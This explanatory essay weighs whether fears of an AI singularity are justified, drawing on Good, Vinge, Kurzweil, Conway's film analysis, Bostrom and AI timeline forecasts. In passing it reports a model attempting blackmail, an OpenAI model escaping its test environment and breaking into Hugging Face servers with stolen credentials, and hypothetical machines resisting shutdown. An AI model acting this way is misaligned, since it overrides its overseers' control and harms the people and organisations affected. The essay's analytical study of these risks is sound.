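# Eschatological technophobia and the technological singularity: how to tell justified from inflated fears of AI

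## What is the singularity, and what can make a fear of it justified or inflated?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function grows towards infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Some people who expect a singularity look forward to it. Others fear that it will end in human extinction, and critics often call that fear irrational. In 2024, the philosopher Daniel Conway named one variety of it "eschatological technophobia", the fear that machines which surpass us will make a final, negative judgment of humankind.

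In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model on more than 370 open problems (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). By August, AI systems at its rival Anthropic were doing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier (GovAI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*). In September, more than 20 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that losing control of such systems could, in the extreme case, lead to human extinction (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

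Suppose a 35-year-old woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and has stopped saving for retirement for that reason. Whether her fear is justified depends partly on what she thinks the singularity is, since at least three different ideas share the name.

### Three versions of the singularity

Most later writers start from an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. An AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks is now called a superintelligence. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good's machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

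Whether the loop runs away depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement leads to, on average. Call this number k. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total levels off at ten. If k is 1.1, every round is bigger than the last, and only physical limits end the process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the condition in much this form in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Good's argument shows that there is a loop, but not that k is above one, and improvements may well get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The September warning acknowledges that research labour has diminishing returns and that some tasks resist automation. It suggests that numbers could overcome both, because only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and copies of an AI system running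 in parallel could add the equivalent of millions.

Good was hopeful. "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," he wrote. He thought it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. In his version, all the danger comes from the possibility that this condition isn't met. People who quote him sometimes leave the condition out, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did in 2005 when he reprinted the passage but ended it just before that point.

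The second idea is about what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction author, argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. Vinge therefore concluded that "our models must be discarded" at the singularity, because the world they describe will be gone. He allowed for routes to it besides AI, including computer networks, brain-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the human intellect.

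Some of what Vinge foresaw frightened him. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the worst, given how humans treat animals. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind locked up, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that sets him free. But he described a golden age too, with something close to immortality. Unpredictability isn't a threat in itself. If nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do, nobody can be sure that it would kill everyone or that it would be kind.

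Kurzweil's version of the singularity is mostly optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose first chapter is The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, he argued that technology grows exponentially and that people misjudge such growth because its early stages look flat. His example is a lake where lily pads keep doubling in number. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later (a factor of 128). Kurzweil thought the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This growth stays finite. It looks like a rupture only to humans who haven't merged with their technology, and he expected people to merge with it. He called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian". He expected people to live as long as they want, but he also wrote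 that the singularity would "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations".

Yudkowsky noticed that the modest forms of these ideas support one another, while the strong forms contradict one another. Anyone who extends a smooth curve to 2099 is predicting a period that, on the strong form of Vinge's view, nobody can predict. The same curve is also too slow if Good's loop starts, because progress would then run at the speed of electronics. A fear that takes its date from Kurzweil, its inscrutable machines from Vinge and its speed from Good has to be made consistent before anyone can assess it.

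The confusion matters more now that prominent people say the singularity has arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so in July 2026 and expected it to be "hugely positive", as Kahn reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund the same thing in a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI has begun to speed up science as a whole, with "great wealth and potentially great peril" to follow. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts agreed on what would count as a singularity but disagreed about whether it is here. The claim that it has arrived is not by itself a warning, since a person can believe it and be delighted.

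The argument that fast progress will lead to catastrophe needs a further premise, usually misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A superintelligence that pursued what people intend might cure diseases, but a misaligned one might be impossible to correct, in which case Good's condition would fail. Misalignment at that level would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but no longer have any say in what happens. People could also cause a catastrophe without misalignment by using obedient machines to do terrible things, which is closer to Kurzweil's worry.

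### Fear, anxiety and phobia

Technophobia is fear or dislike of advanced technology. Most definitions add that the fear is irrational, but some writers apply the word to justified fears as well, so calling someone technophobic is ambiguous. Much of the research on technophobia has concerned everyday unease with computers. Michelle Weil and Larry Rosen surveyed 3,392 first-year university students in 23 countries between 1992 and 1994 and classed 29% of them as highly technophobic. In Japan the figure was 58%. A student's dread of using a computer has little in common with a computer scientist's dread of what computers may do in twenty years, so findings about the first are not evidence about the second.

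Psychologists usually distinguish fear, which has an object, from anxiety, which may have none that the person can name. The woman with the 5% estimate has a fear, because she can say what she is afraid of, and someone could in principle persuade her to fear it more or less. Her colleague feels uneasy whenever AI comes up in the news but can't say what he expects to happen. His unease might be a sensible response to a confusing period, but until he names an event that could be given a probability, there isn't much for him to be right or wrong about.

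The clinical sense of "phobia" is narrower still. Clinicians diagnose a specific phobia when an object or situation almost always triggers immediate fear, the person avoids it or endures it with intense distress, and this persists (typically for six months or more) and causes serious distress or disrupts ordinary life. The fear must also be out of proportion to the actual danger. Clinicians can judge this for spiders or lifts because they know roughly how large the danger is, but nobody knows how large the danger of extinction by AI is, and people disagree about it. Someone who calls a fear of AI catastrophe a phobia is assuming an answer to that disagreement and would need to argue for it separately.

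### The parts of a fear

Her fear has several parts, and a critic can accept some of them while rejecting others.

Assessing a fear of AI starts with identifying the feared event. Someone who fears extinction has a definite event in mind, but people who say they are "afraid of AI" may mean unemployment, surveillance, fraud, war or extinction, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Severity is tied to the event but needs separate assessment, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves survivors who might recover, while extinction leaves none.

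Her estimate of a 5% chance of extinction is also a claim about the world, and she might have reached it by weighing the arguments or by averaging the estimates from two podcasts. If the evidence supports a figure near 5%, her belief is reasonable even though she thinks extinction is unlikely. People often miss this and take any talk of extinction as a prediction of it.

A prediction can be wrong about timing and right about the rest. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. That counts against his timing, but much less against his account of what such a machine could do. Vinge, who knew that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Timing also matters in practice for the woman of 35. If she retires at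 67 and the 5% is spread evenly over the rest of the century, only a little over 2 percentage points of it fall before she retires.

The strength of the feeling is harder to judge, because there is no rule for how much fear a given probability warrants. Two people can agree on the facts and both put the risk at 5%, yet one is calm and the other is unable to work. Fear can also be too weak. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 30% and feels nothing has probably not grasped what that estimate means.

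Her decision to stop saving, however, is a mistake. Even if the entire 5% risk fell before her retirement, there would be a 95% chance that AI does not wipe out humanity first and that she needs the money. More than one in ten Americans of her age will die before 67 of ordinary causes, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason not to save. A toy model shows roughly how much she should adjust. Suppose she divides a fixed sum between working life and old age, with no interest, and each extra dollar matters less the more she already has (logarithmic utility). If she is certain to reach old age, the best plan is to save half. If she reaches it with probability p, the best share to save is p/(1 + p), which is 48.7% when p is 95% and a third when p is 50%. Her own estimate therefore justifies saving only slightly less. To justify stopping altogether, she would need either a far higher probability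 or a different belief, for instance that AI will soon make everyone so rich that pensions won't matter, and she would have to defend the probability of that separately.

Her choice also does nothing to reduce the danger. If she had written to her representative about AI safety, the same 5% might have justified the hour it took.

A fear is inflated if its implied probability, severity, urgency or prescribed response goes beyond what the evidence supports. Her fear may be inflated only in its response. Her empty pension account doesn't show that AI is harmless, but even a sound estimate of the danger wouldn't justify the empty account.

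### Justified fears and fears that come true

A warning is well-founded if the evidence available when someone gives it supports its stated probability, severity and urgency. Suppose someone warns in 2026 that humanity has only a 95% chance of surviving to 2100. If humanity does survive, that won't show she was wrong, because she thought survival was likely and later events can't change what the evidence was in 2026. New evidence can, however, change which fears are justified. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, wrote that human-level AI has gone in a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. A fear that went beyond the evidence in 2016 could be reasonable now without having been justified then.

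Conversely, an unjustified fear can come true by luck. Suppose her brother is certain that machines will kill everyone in 2040 because he saw it in a film. If they do, his prediction will have been correct, but he will still have had no good reason for it.

Outcomes can be evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates. If a forecaster correctly assigns a 5% probability to each of a hundred unrelated dangers, about five should occur, and there is only a 0.6% chance that none will. If none did, that would be good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. Precautions also make outcomes harder to interpret. If governments heed a warning and the danger passes, people see the same uneventful decades they would have seen if the danger had never existed.

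All of this also applies to people who aren't worried. Someone who puts the risk at zero in 2026 without looking into it won't have shown that they were right to be calm just because they live to see 2100.

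## What do films about machine judgment teach people to fear?

Conway (2024) observes in *Eschatological Technophobia* that in many films about machines destroying humanity, the machines escape human control and also pass judgment on humankind as a whole, nearly always finding against it. Conway defines eschatological technophobia as an "irrational (or artificially amplified) fear" of any technological advance that people expect to end in such a judgment.

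Conway's definition of eschatological technophobia is narrower than the name suggests. It excludes someone who fears losing her job to AI, because she doesn't expect a verdict. It also excludes reasonable fears, because Conway made irrationality part of the definition.

### A verdict that people suspect they deserve

Eschatology is the study of the "last things", the events that end history. Conway finds roughly the same sequence in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Prophets tell a sinful people that God is angry with them. The dead rise, God judges everyone who has ever lived and punishes the guilty, and a just ruler then presides over an age of peace for the righteous. In the Book of Revelation, the dead stand before a white throne and answer for their deeds, which are recorded in books.

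Science fiction directors keep the day of reckoning but replace God as judge with machines that humans created to do their work. Conway thinks this makes psychological sense because nobody is in a better position to assess us than machines that have known us first as masters and later as inferiors, much as grown children know their parents or freed slaves know their former owners.

On his reading, the typical story is therefore less about losing control of the machines than about a worse fear, that they will find people guilty, or merely superfluous, and be right. The humans in these films are selfish, short-sighted and quick to fight, and their achievements don't make up for the damage they do. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, even the friendly android Vision agrees with the murderous Ultron that humankind is doomed, although he finds "grace" in its failings and considers it a privilege to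 live among people.

Then a hero appears, such as John Connor in the *Terminator* films or Thomas Anderson in *The Matrix*, both of whom Conway calls reformed slackers. They win humanity a reprieve through self-sacrifice, wild gambles and leaps of faith, which machines supposedly can't copy. The machines were wrong to judge humankind by how lazy it is every day instead of by what it is at its best.

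Conway dislikes this ending because if people become their best selves only when something is trying to kill them, they have a reason to seek out such threats, and will eventually find one they can't beat. He also thinks it is a fairy tale that a few rebels could defeat a machine that far exceeded human intelligence. I. J. Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to keep under control, doesn't allow for a rescue by survivors either. So these films can mislead in both directions. A viewer might expect machines to condemn humanity, yet worry too little about a real superintelligence because he also expects courage to save everyone at the last minute.

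Conway thinks people who fear a guilty verdict have a deeper fear that humans don't matter. People pay little attention to the intelligence of other animals, and a superintelligence might pay as little to human intelligence. A death sentence would at least prove that a superior being had noticed humans. He calls this a dark narcissism, because it takes some vanity to believe that one's crimes deserve an apocalypse.

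That may be true of some viewers, but Conway bases the claim on his interpretation of films, not on interviews or surveys of viewers. Hostile machines may also be common because a film needs an antagonist, and a computer that ignores everybody makes a poor one. Even if he is right that viewers long to be important, that motive has no bearing on the size of the danger.

### Skynet and the flawless machine

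Conway's main test case is Skynet, the American military system in the *Terminator* films. When Skynet becomes self-aware and technicians try to disable it, it launches American nuclear missiles to provoke a worldwide nuclear war that it expects to survive. Conway finds this hasty, vindictive and undeserved, since the people of Los Angeles in 1984 are guilty of little worse than materialism and superficiality. It is also bad strategy, because Skynet fails to foresee the resistance and later opens a route through time that the rebels can also use. Although Skynet no longer obeys its makers, it still thinks like a more paranoid version of the weapon they built.

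From this he concludes that Skynet is "heteronomous", meaning that something outside it still governs what it does. A genuinely autonomous machine, he argues, would by definition have got rid of every discernible trace of its flawed human origins, and Skynet still carries such traces. He thinks people would be right to fear it because flawed humans made it in their own image. The destruction it causes might support a case against unregulated technology, but it "does not speak meaningfully against the Singularity itself".

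Conway's essay changes the meaning of "autonomous" partway through. Early on, an autonomous machine is one that has escaped its creators' control and can set its own goals, and the singularity is the moment when AI equals or surpasses human intelligence. When Conway discusses Skynet, an autonomous machine must also be free of inherited faults. Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's versions of the singularity don't require that. A machine could outdo every human at engineering and strategy, improve itself very quickly, and still be paranoid.

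The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave reasons to doubt that a very intelligent machine would correct its own faults. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a final goal as something an agent wants for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a beach. He adds that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it will achieve them more fully if it still has them later. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become more compassionate.

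For Skynet, this divides Conway's argument into two cases. If Skynet's paranoia consists of false beliefs about how dangerous people are, greater intelligence should correct it, since false beliefs lead to bad plans. But if Skynet wants to eliminate every possible threat, however unlikely, greater intelligence would make it better at doing so. It would also have a reason to resist becoming gentler, since it would see that a gentler Skynet would eliminate fewer threats.

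Conway could reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would grasp moral truths and change its behavior. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them. His thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a malign one, but the possibility alone is enough to refute an argument that relies on definition.

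There is also some evidence that machines can take on human faults, and even the behavior people fear in stories. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that fiction about evil AI had led its chatbot Claude to attempt blackmail (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). In a controlled experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained language models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. The models behaved notably worse when the text included extra documents about misaligned AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

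These were small models, far from a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether such faults would survive many rounds of self-improvement. But the results are a reason not to assume that the faults would disappear. Under Conway's argument, the makers are to blame rather than the machine, but the danger is no smaller. Even if a flawless superintelligence would be safe, flawed people in a hurry might build a flawed one first.

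### Kinder judges

Conway prefers two films that don't condemn humanity. In Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014), blight is making the Earth uninhabitable, but Nolan doesn't blame human greed for it. The robots are reliable and selfless, and their designers didn't make them look like people. When a wormhole appears near Saturn, scientists take it for a gift from unknown benefactors, who the hero later concludes are humans of the future. In Denis Villeneuve's *Arrival* (2016), aliens who find humankind inadequate but capable of improvement bring a language that lets those who master it experience the future as well as the past. Conway generally praises the film, but this offer makes him uneasy. The linguist who learns the language never consents to what it does to her mind, and he compares the aliens' approach to a protection racket.

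Neither film is much of a guide to AI, since the superior minds are aliens in one and future humans in the other, while the robots are good tools. The optimism in *Interstellar* is no better supported than the fear in *The Terminator*. Conway acknowledges that the scientists have no evidence for their benefactors and that their belief in them is narcissistic too, but he thinks Nolan presents this narcissism as healthy. It may well help people to act, but it has the same defect as the dark kind, since both rest on the assumption that superior minds think about us at all. Conway notices something similar in Kurzweil, who promises the paradise of religious prophecy and leaves out the suffering that usually comes first.

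### Harm without a verdict

Most researchers who warn about AI make arguments that don't involve machines judging people. In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policy makers, the computer scientist Eden (2016) distinguished "pulp" singularities from the hypotheses that scientists and philosophers have defended. In the pulp versions, malevolent machines hunt people down or farm them for electricity, although Eden points out that a human body generates about as much electricity as a potato and costs far more to feed. Nearly all of the scientists and philosophers reject the robot uprising. Critics still kept attacking the plots of films, and some attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly disowned them.

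Eden wrote that in the serious hypotheses, the danger comes from indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and have no wish to enslave the species. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. Builders of a motorway don't hate the ants whose hill is in the way. Eden also cited Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly make manufacturing paperclips its top goal. It starts converting the Earth, and then space, into paperclip factories.

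In a 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. More computers would give it more decimals, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy without limit. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would stop the calculation. People are a physical resource and a possible threat. The machine might cooperate with them while that produced more decimals, then turn on them once it expected to do better without them. It doesn't need to judge whether humankind deserves to exist. Yudkowsky writes that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. Nate Soares quotes this in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds that there is a lot of energy in the biosphere.

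An indifferent machine would produce this result only if it also had a goal that conflicts with what people need, and enough power to achieve it. People are indifferent to most ants, and most ants are fine. Eden goes further and suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior being may become. That extrapolates from how people treat other species, which is an imperfect guide because people spend a good deal of money protecting some much less intelligent animals.

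Conway also considers indifferent machines, but he makes them milder. He writes that if people got in the way, the machines might displace them as we relocate animals that wander into our gardens. But a person who carries a hedgehog to the next field, when it would be easier to mow over it, cares about the hedgehog at least a little. A completely indifferent machine would relocate people only if that were the easiest option.

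Both men also use the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who sets magical forces going and can't stop them. Conway thinks the recurring fear of ending up like the apprentice makes these films technophobic. Eden thinks the apprentice illustrates the real problem much better than the Terminator does. They disagree less than it seems, because the apprentice's problem is loss of control, and that part of the films' plot doesn't depend on the verdict Conway objects to.

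Fear of a machine that judges people calls for a different response than fear of one that is indifferent to them. People who expected a judge could prepare by becoming better people, as the films' heroes do. Courage and kindness would make no difference to a machine whose only goal was to calculate decimals of pi. People would have to get its goals right before they switched it on, or make sure they could still switch it off.

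Skynet is a poor example of a judge, since it doesn't hate humanity. The pseudonymous writer skluug pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, after hearing AI risk advocates dismiss the *Terminator* comparison on the grounds that real AI wouldn't hate humanity. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation. The speech condemning humankind as a plague comes from *The Matrix*.

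Skluug suspects that advocates disown *The Terminator* mainly because it sounds silly. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, and added that the relevant part of the story is Skynet starting a nuclear war off screen, not androids carrying shotguns. Both are right about the plot, so Eden's "malevolent" and Conway's "vindictive" fit Skynet badly. The films are still misleading about the odds, because they show a roughly even fight. Skluug thinks that if this is an objection, it makes the real risk "worse than Terminator".

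The comparison has spread to real events. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. People began calling the date "Skynet Day", according to Kellman and Bahr's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The break-in was a failure of control, and a machine can break into a server without holding any view of humankind.

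### Why the label can't refute a warning

Eden's sorting doesn't show that the serious hypotheses are true. He wrote that nobody knew how likely people were to lose control of future AI, and that the debate had barely begun. Conway's essay can't settle the matter either, because he analyses films and doesn't estimate probabilities. He says in an endnote that he doesn't regard every reservation about the singularity as irrational or inflated, and he cites warnings by Vinge and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

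Critics who borrow his term can easily overlook that endnote. As with "phobia", they have to show separately that the fear is irrational, and once they have, the term adds nothing to their case. For example, the warning that researchers gave in September 2026 about losing control of AI doesn't depend on machines having any interest in human guilt. A critic who applies the term to those researchers therefore gains nothing by arguing that machines have no such interest.

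The term is more useful to people examining their own fear. They can imagine a machine with the same powers but no opinion of them, and see whether they are still afraid. The brother of the woman with the 5% estimate might find that most of his dread came from the idea of being condemned. She would have no reason to change her estimate, since a machine that kills her for the electricity is as bad for her as one that kills her because it thinks she deserves it.

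## Does a resemblance to religious prophecy count against a warning?

A warning about AI can sound religious even if it doesn't involve a machine that passes judgment. The person giving it may claim that the world as we know it will soon end, that few people see this coming, and that what people do in the next few years matters more than anything before. Apocalypticism is the scholarly term for the belief that history is heading for an imminent, total and final transformation. Critics often treat the resemblance to religious prophecy as a reason to ignore the warning.

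### What the scholars studied

The best-known comparison is Robert Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil expect that evolution will soon free human minds from bodies that learn slowly and die, and that people will live forever as software. They also expect to bring back the dead as simulations.

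These are hopes of salvation, with little fear in them. Moravec thought that antisocial software would "sell poorly". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) defines "Apocalyptic AI" by its division of mind from body, its despair at the body's limits, and its vision of a glorious new world of machine intelligence, which people enter by uploading their minds. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reject nearly all of that. Geraci also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. He wants people to notice the religious content because it influences public debate and funding.

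Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses a wider category of beliefs that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. It includes fears of AI, but also eugenics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, and the panic about computers failing in the year 2000. The anthropologist Beth Singler looked more closely at how people experience fear, doing fieldwork online and in person among groups interested in the singularity and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the despair she found. Such fieldwork, however, can't establish whether the danger people fear is real.

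In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, James Hughes (2008) treats a resemblance to prophecy as a reason to check a warning more carefully. He describes millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and finds it from medieval France to China, as well as in fascism and revolutionary socialism. He thinks it can make people overestimate a catastrophic risk, underestimate it, or become fatalistic about it. He wants people to know about these biases so that they can separate sound assessments of risk from "psycho-cultural baggage".

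### The debunking argument

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides end-times stories into six steps: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot argues that fears of AI follow the same steps, with mass unemployment as the troubles, misaligned superintelligence as the threat and AI researchers as the rescuers. Thelot concludes that policy makers can give the warnings less weight, because they are mainly interesting for the "repressed ancient anxieties" they reveal.

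Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Warnings about AI have the structure of apocalyptic belief.
2. People hold beliefs with that structure because of psychological or cultural needs.
3. Beliefs that people hold for such reasons don't track the truth, because people would hold them whether or not they were true.
4. So warnings about AI deserve little credence.

Warnings about AI do share a structure with religious prophecy, but only loosely. Thelot gets a full match partly by combining the views of people who disagree. Kurzweil promises that technology will free people from their bodies, while Yudkowsky warns of a machine that kills everyone, with no paradise afterwards. (Some people who warn about AI expect something like paradise if the machines turn out to have the right goals, so Thelot didn't invent the match.) Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial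 Imagination, 1626–2030*, quotes a list of differences between the singularity and the Rapture that someone, presumably a believer in the singularity, added to Wikipedia. According to the list, the singularity's outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders get no privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. Hughes adds that most of these enthusiasts expected to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. The point about human action is still a good one, because in the ancient apocalypses God has fixed the outcome in advance, whereas people who warn about AI usually want someone to prevent the disaster.

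Thelot's six steps are also general enough to fit real dangers. One example Thelot gives of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to practise changing its course.

There is some evidence that culture affects how people feel about machines. Geraci contrasts the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto see sacred power in objects as well as in people, and where priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. But his comparison is about how readily people welcome robots, so it gives little support to a critic who argues that Westerners fear AI because they grew up with the Book of Revelation. A Japanese engineer who welcomes a robot may still worry about a superintelligence.

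It is also too easy to find a need behind any opinion. Hope comforts people, fear lets them feel important (as Conway suspected of filmgoers), and calm spares them the trouble of worrying. If every view of AI can be explained by a need, such an explanation can't count against only one of them. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 to bring the singularity sooner, and changed his mind after concluding that a superintelligence wouldn't be kind by default. A need for salvation would have been a reason to keep his first opinion, so it doesn't seem to explain the change.

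Nuclear war and climate change are good tests of the claim that apocalyptic beliefs don't track the truth. Geraci and Robinson mention both as things people popularly call an apocalypse, and Hughes writes that the nuclear threat energized religious and secular apocalypticism in the 1950s. Both dangers are also real. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and thermometer readings show that the world has warmed by more than 1°C since the late nineteenth century. Both have inflated versions too, such as the belief that climate change will kill everyone within a decade or two, and people need physics and measurements to tell these from the sound ones. The comparison shows that a warning can sound apocalyptic and still describe a real danger. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because the evidence for an AI catastrophe is much less direct.

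H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs before anyone knew how to build one. In the novel, the bombs destroy the great cities, and the survivors set up a world government and enter an age of plenty, which follows the apocalyptic pattern of tribulation and then paradise. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what it could lead to. A critic who dismissed Szilard's worry because it came from a utopian novel would have committed the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin. The worry had to be judged by whether neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, and they can.

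The resemblance could still be weak evidence against a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of warnings about imaginary catastrophes have an apocalyptic form, and 60% of warnings about real ones do. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 5% chance before noticing the form of the warning should lower that chance to 3.4%. To lower it to 0.5%, she would have to think only about 9% of warnings about real catastrophes have that form. This seems far too low, since almost any account of a real threat to everyone will include a danger, a warning and a possible rescue.

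### When the origin of a belief does matter

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined pills that give people beliefs about Napoleon. Suppose you learn that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone slipped you such a pill. You then have no reason to think he lost, although the belief could still be true. Once you look it up, the pill no longer matters, because you can judge the belief by the historical evidence.

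The origin of a belief counts against it when nothing else supports it. If a man is certain that machines will kill everyone in 2040 because he saw it in a film, he would believe it whether or not it was true. His sister may have first heard of the danger from the same film, but if she then weighed arguments that other people can check, a critic has to answer those arguments.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which position someone is in. A claim is suspect if its date fails and the prophet announces a new one without changing the reasoning behind it, or if no observation would count against it. The American preacher William Miller read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years, counted from 457 BC, and expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844. When that failed, his followers adjusted the calendar and settled on October 22. When that failed too, some of them decided that the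 date was right but the event had happened in heaven, where nobody could observe it.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions, most of them related to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. This record counts against the methods that produced it, so a new date calculated from the Book of Daniel deserves almost no credence. It counts against a date calculated from trends in computing only if that calculation shares a fault with the religious ones.

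A receding date doesn't prove that a forecaster is at fault, however. Suppose she thinks a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median date, by which she thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived, is always about six and a half years away. Each year without the breakthrough pushes that date back by a year, although she has made no mistake. A forecaster's reasons for moving a date are therefore more informative than the fact that it moved.

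### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. Nine months later, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the destruction of humanity, and these reports made him sound like one of Miller's followers.

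In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project described how its dates had changed, and it has explained later changes as it made them. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All dates are medians except those in the last row.

| When | Forecast | Main reasons given |
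|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI in 2028 (before: 2027) | Colleagues' argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work |
| July 2025 | Eli Lifland: AGI in 2033 (before: 2031) | Corrections to the group's model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI around 2030 (before: end of 2029). Lifland: 2035 (before: 2033) | Progress slower than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
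| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: full automation of coding in mid-2028 (before: late 2029). Lifland: mid-2030 (before: early 2032) | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: full automation of coding in November 2027 | New methods based on programmers' speedup and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | All authors: AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 | Estimate of a large speedup at Anthropic |

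The forecast dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and much of the movement came from changed estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected a smaller speedup before that point. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier because a large speedup seemed to have arrived. Even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup of that size less than a 4% chance by November. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why.

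The forecasters also make predictions that observations can prove wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centers, and that the speedup from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

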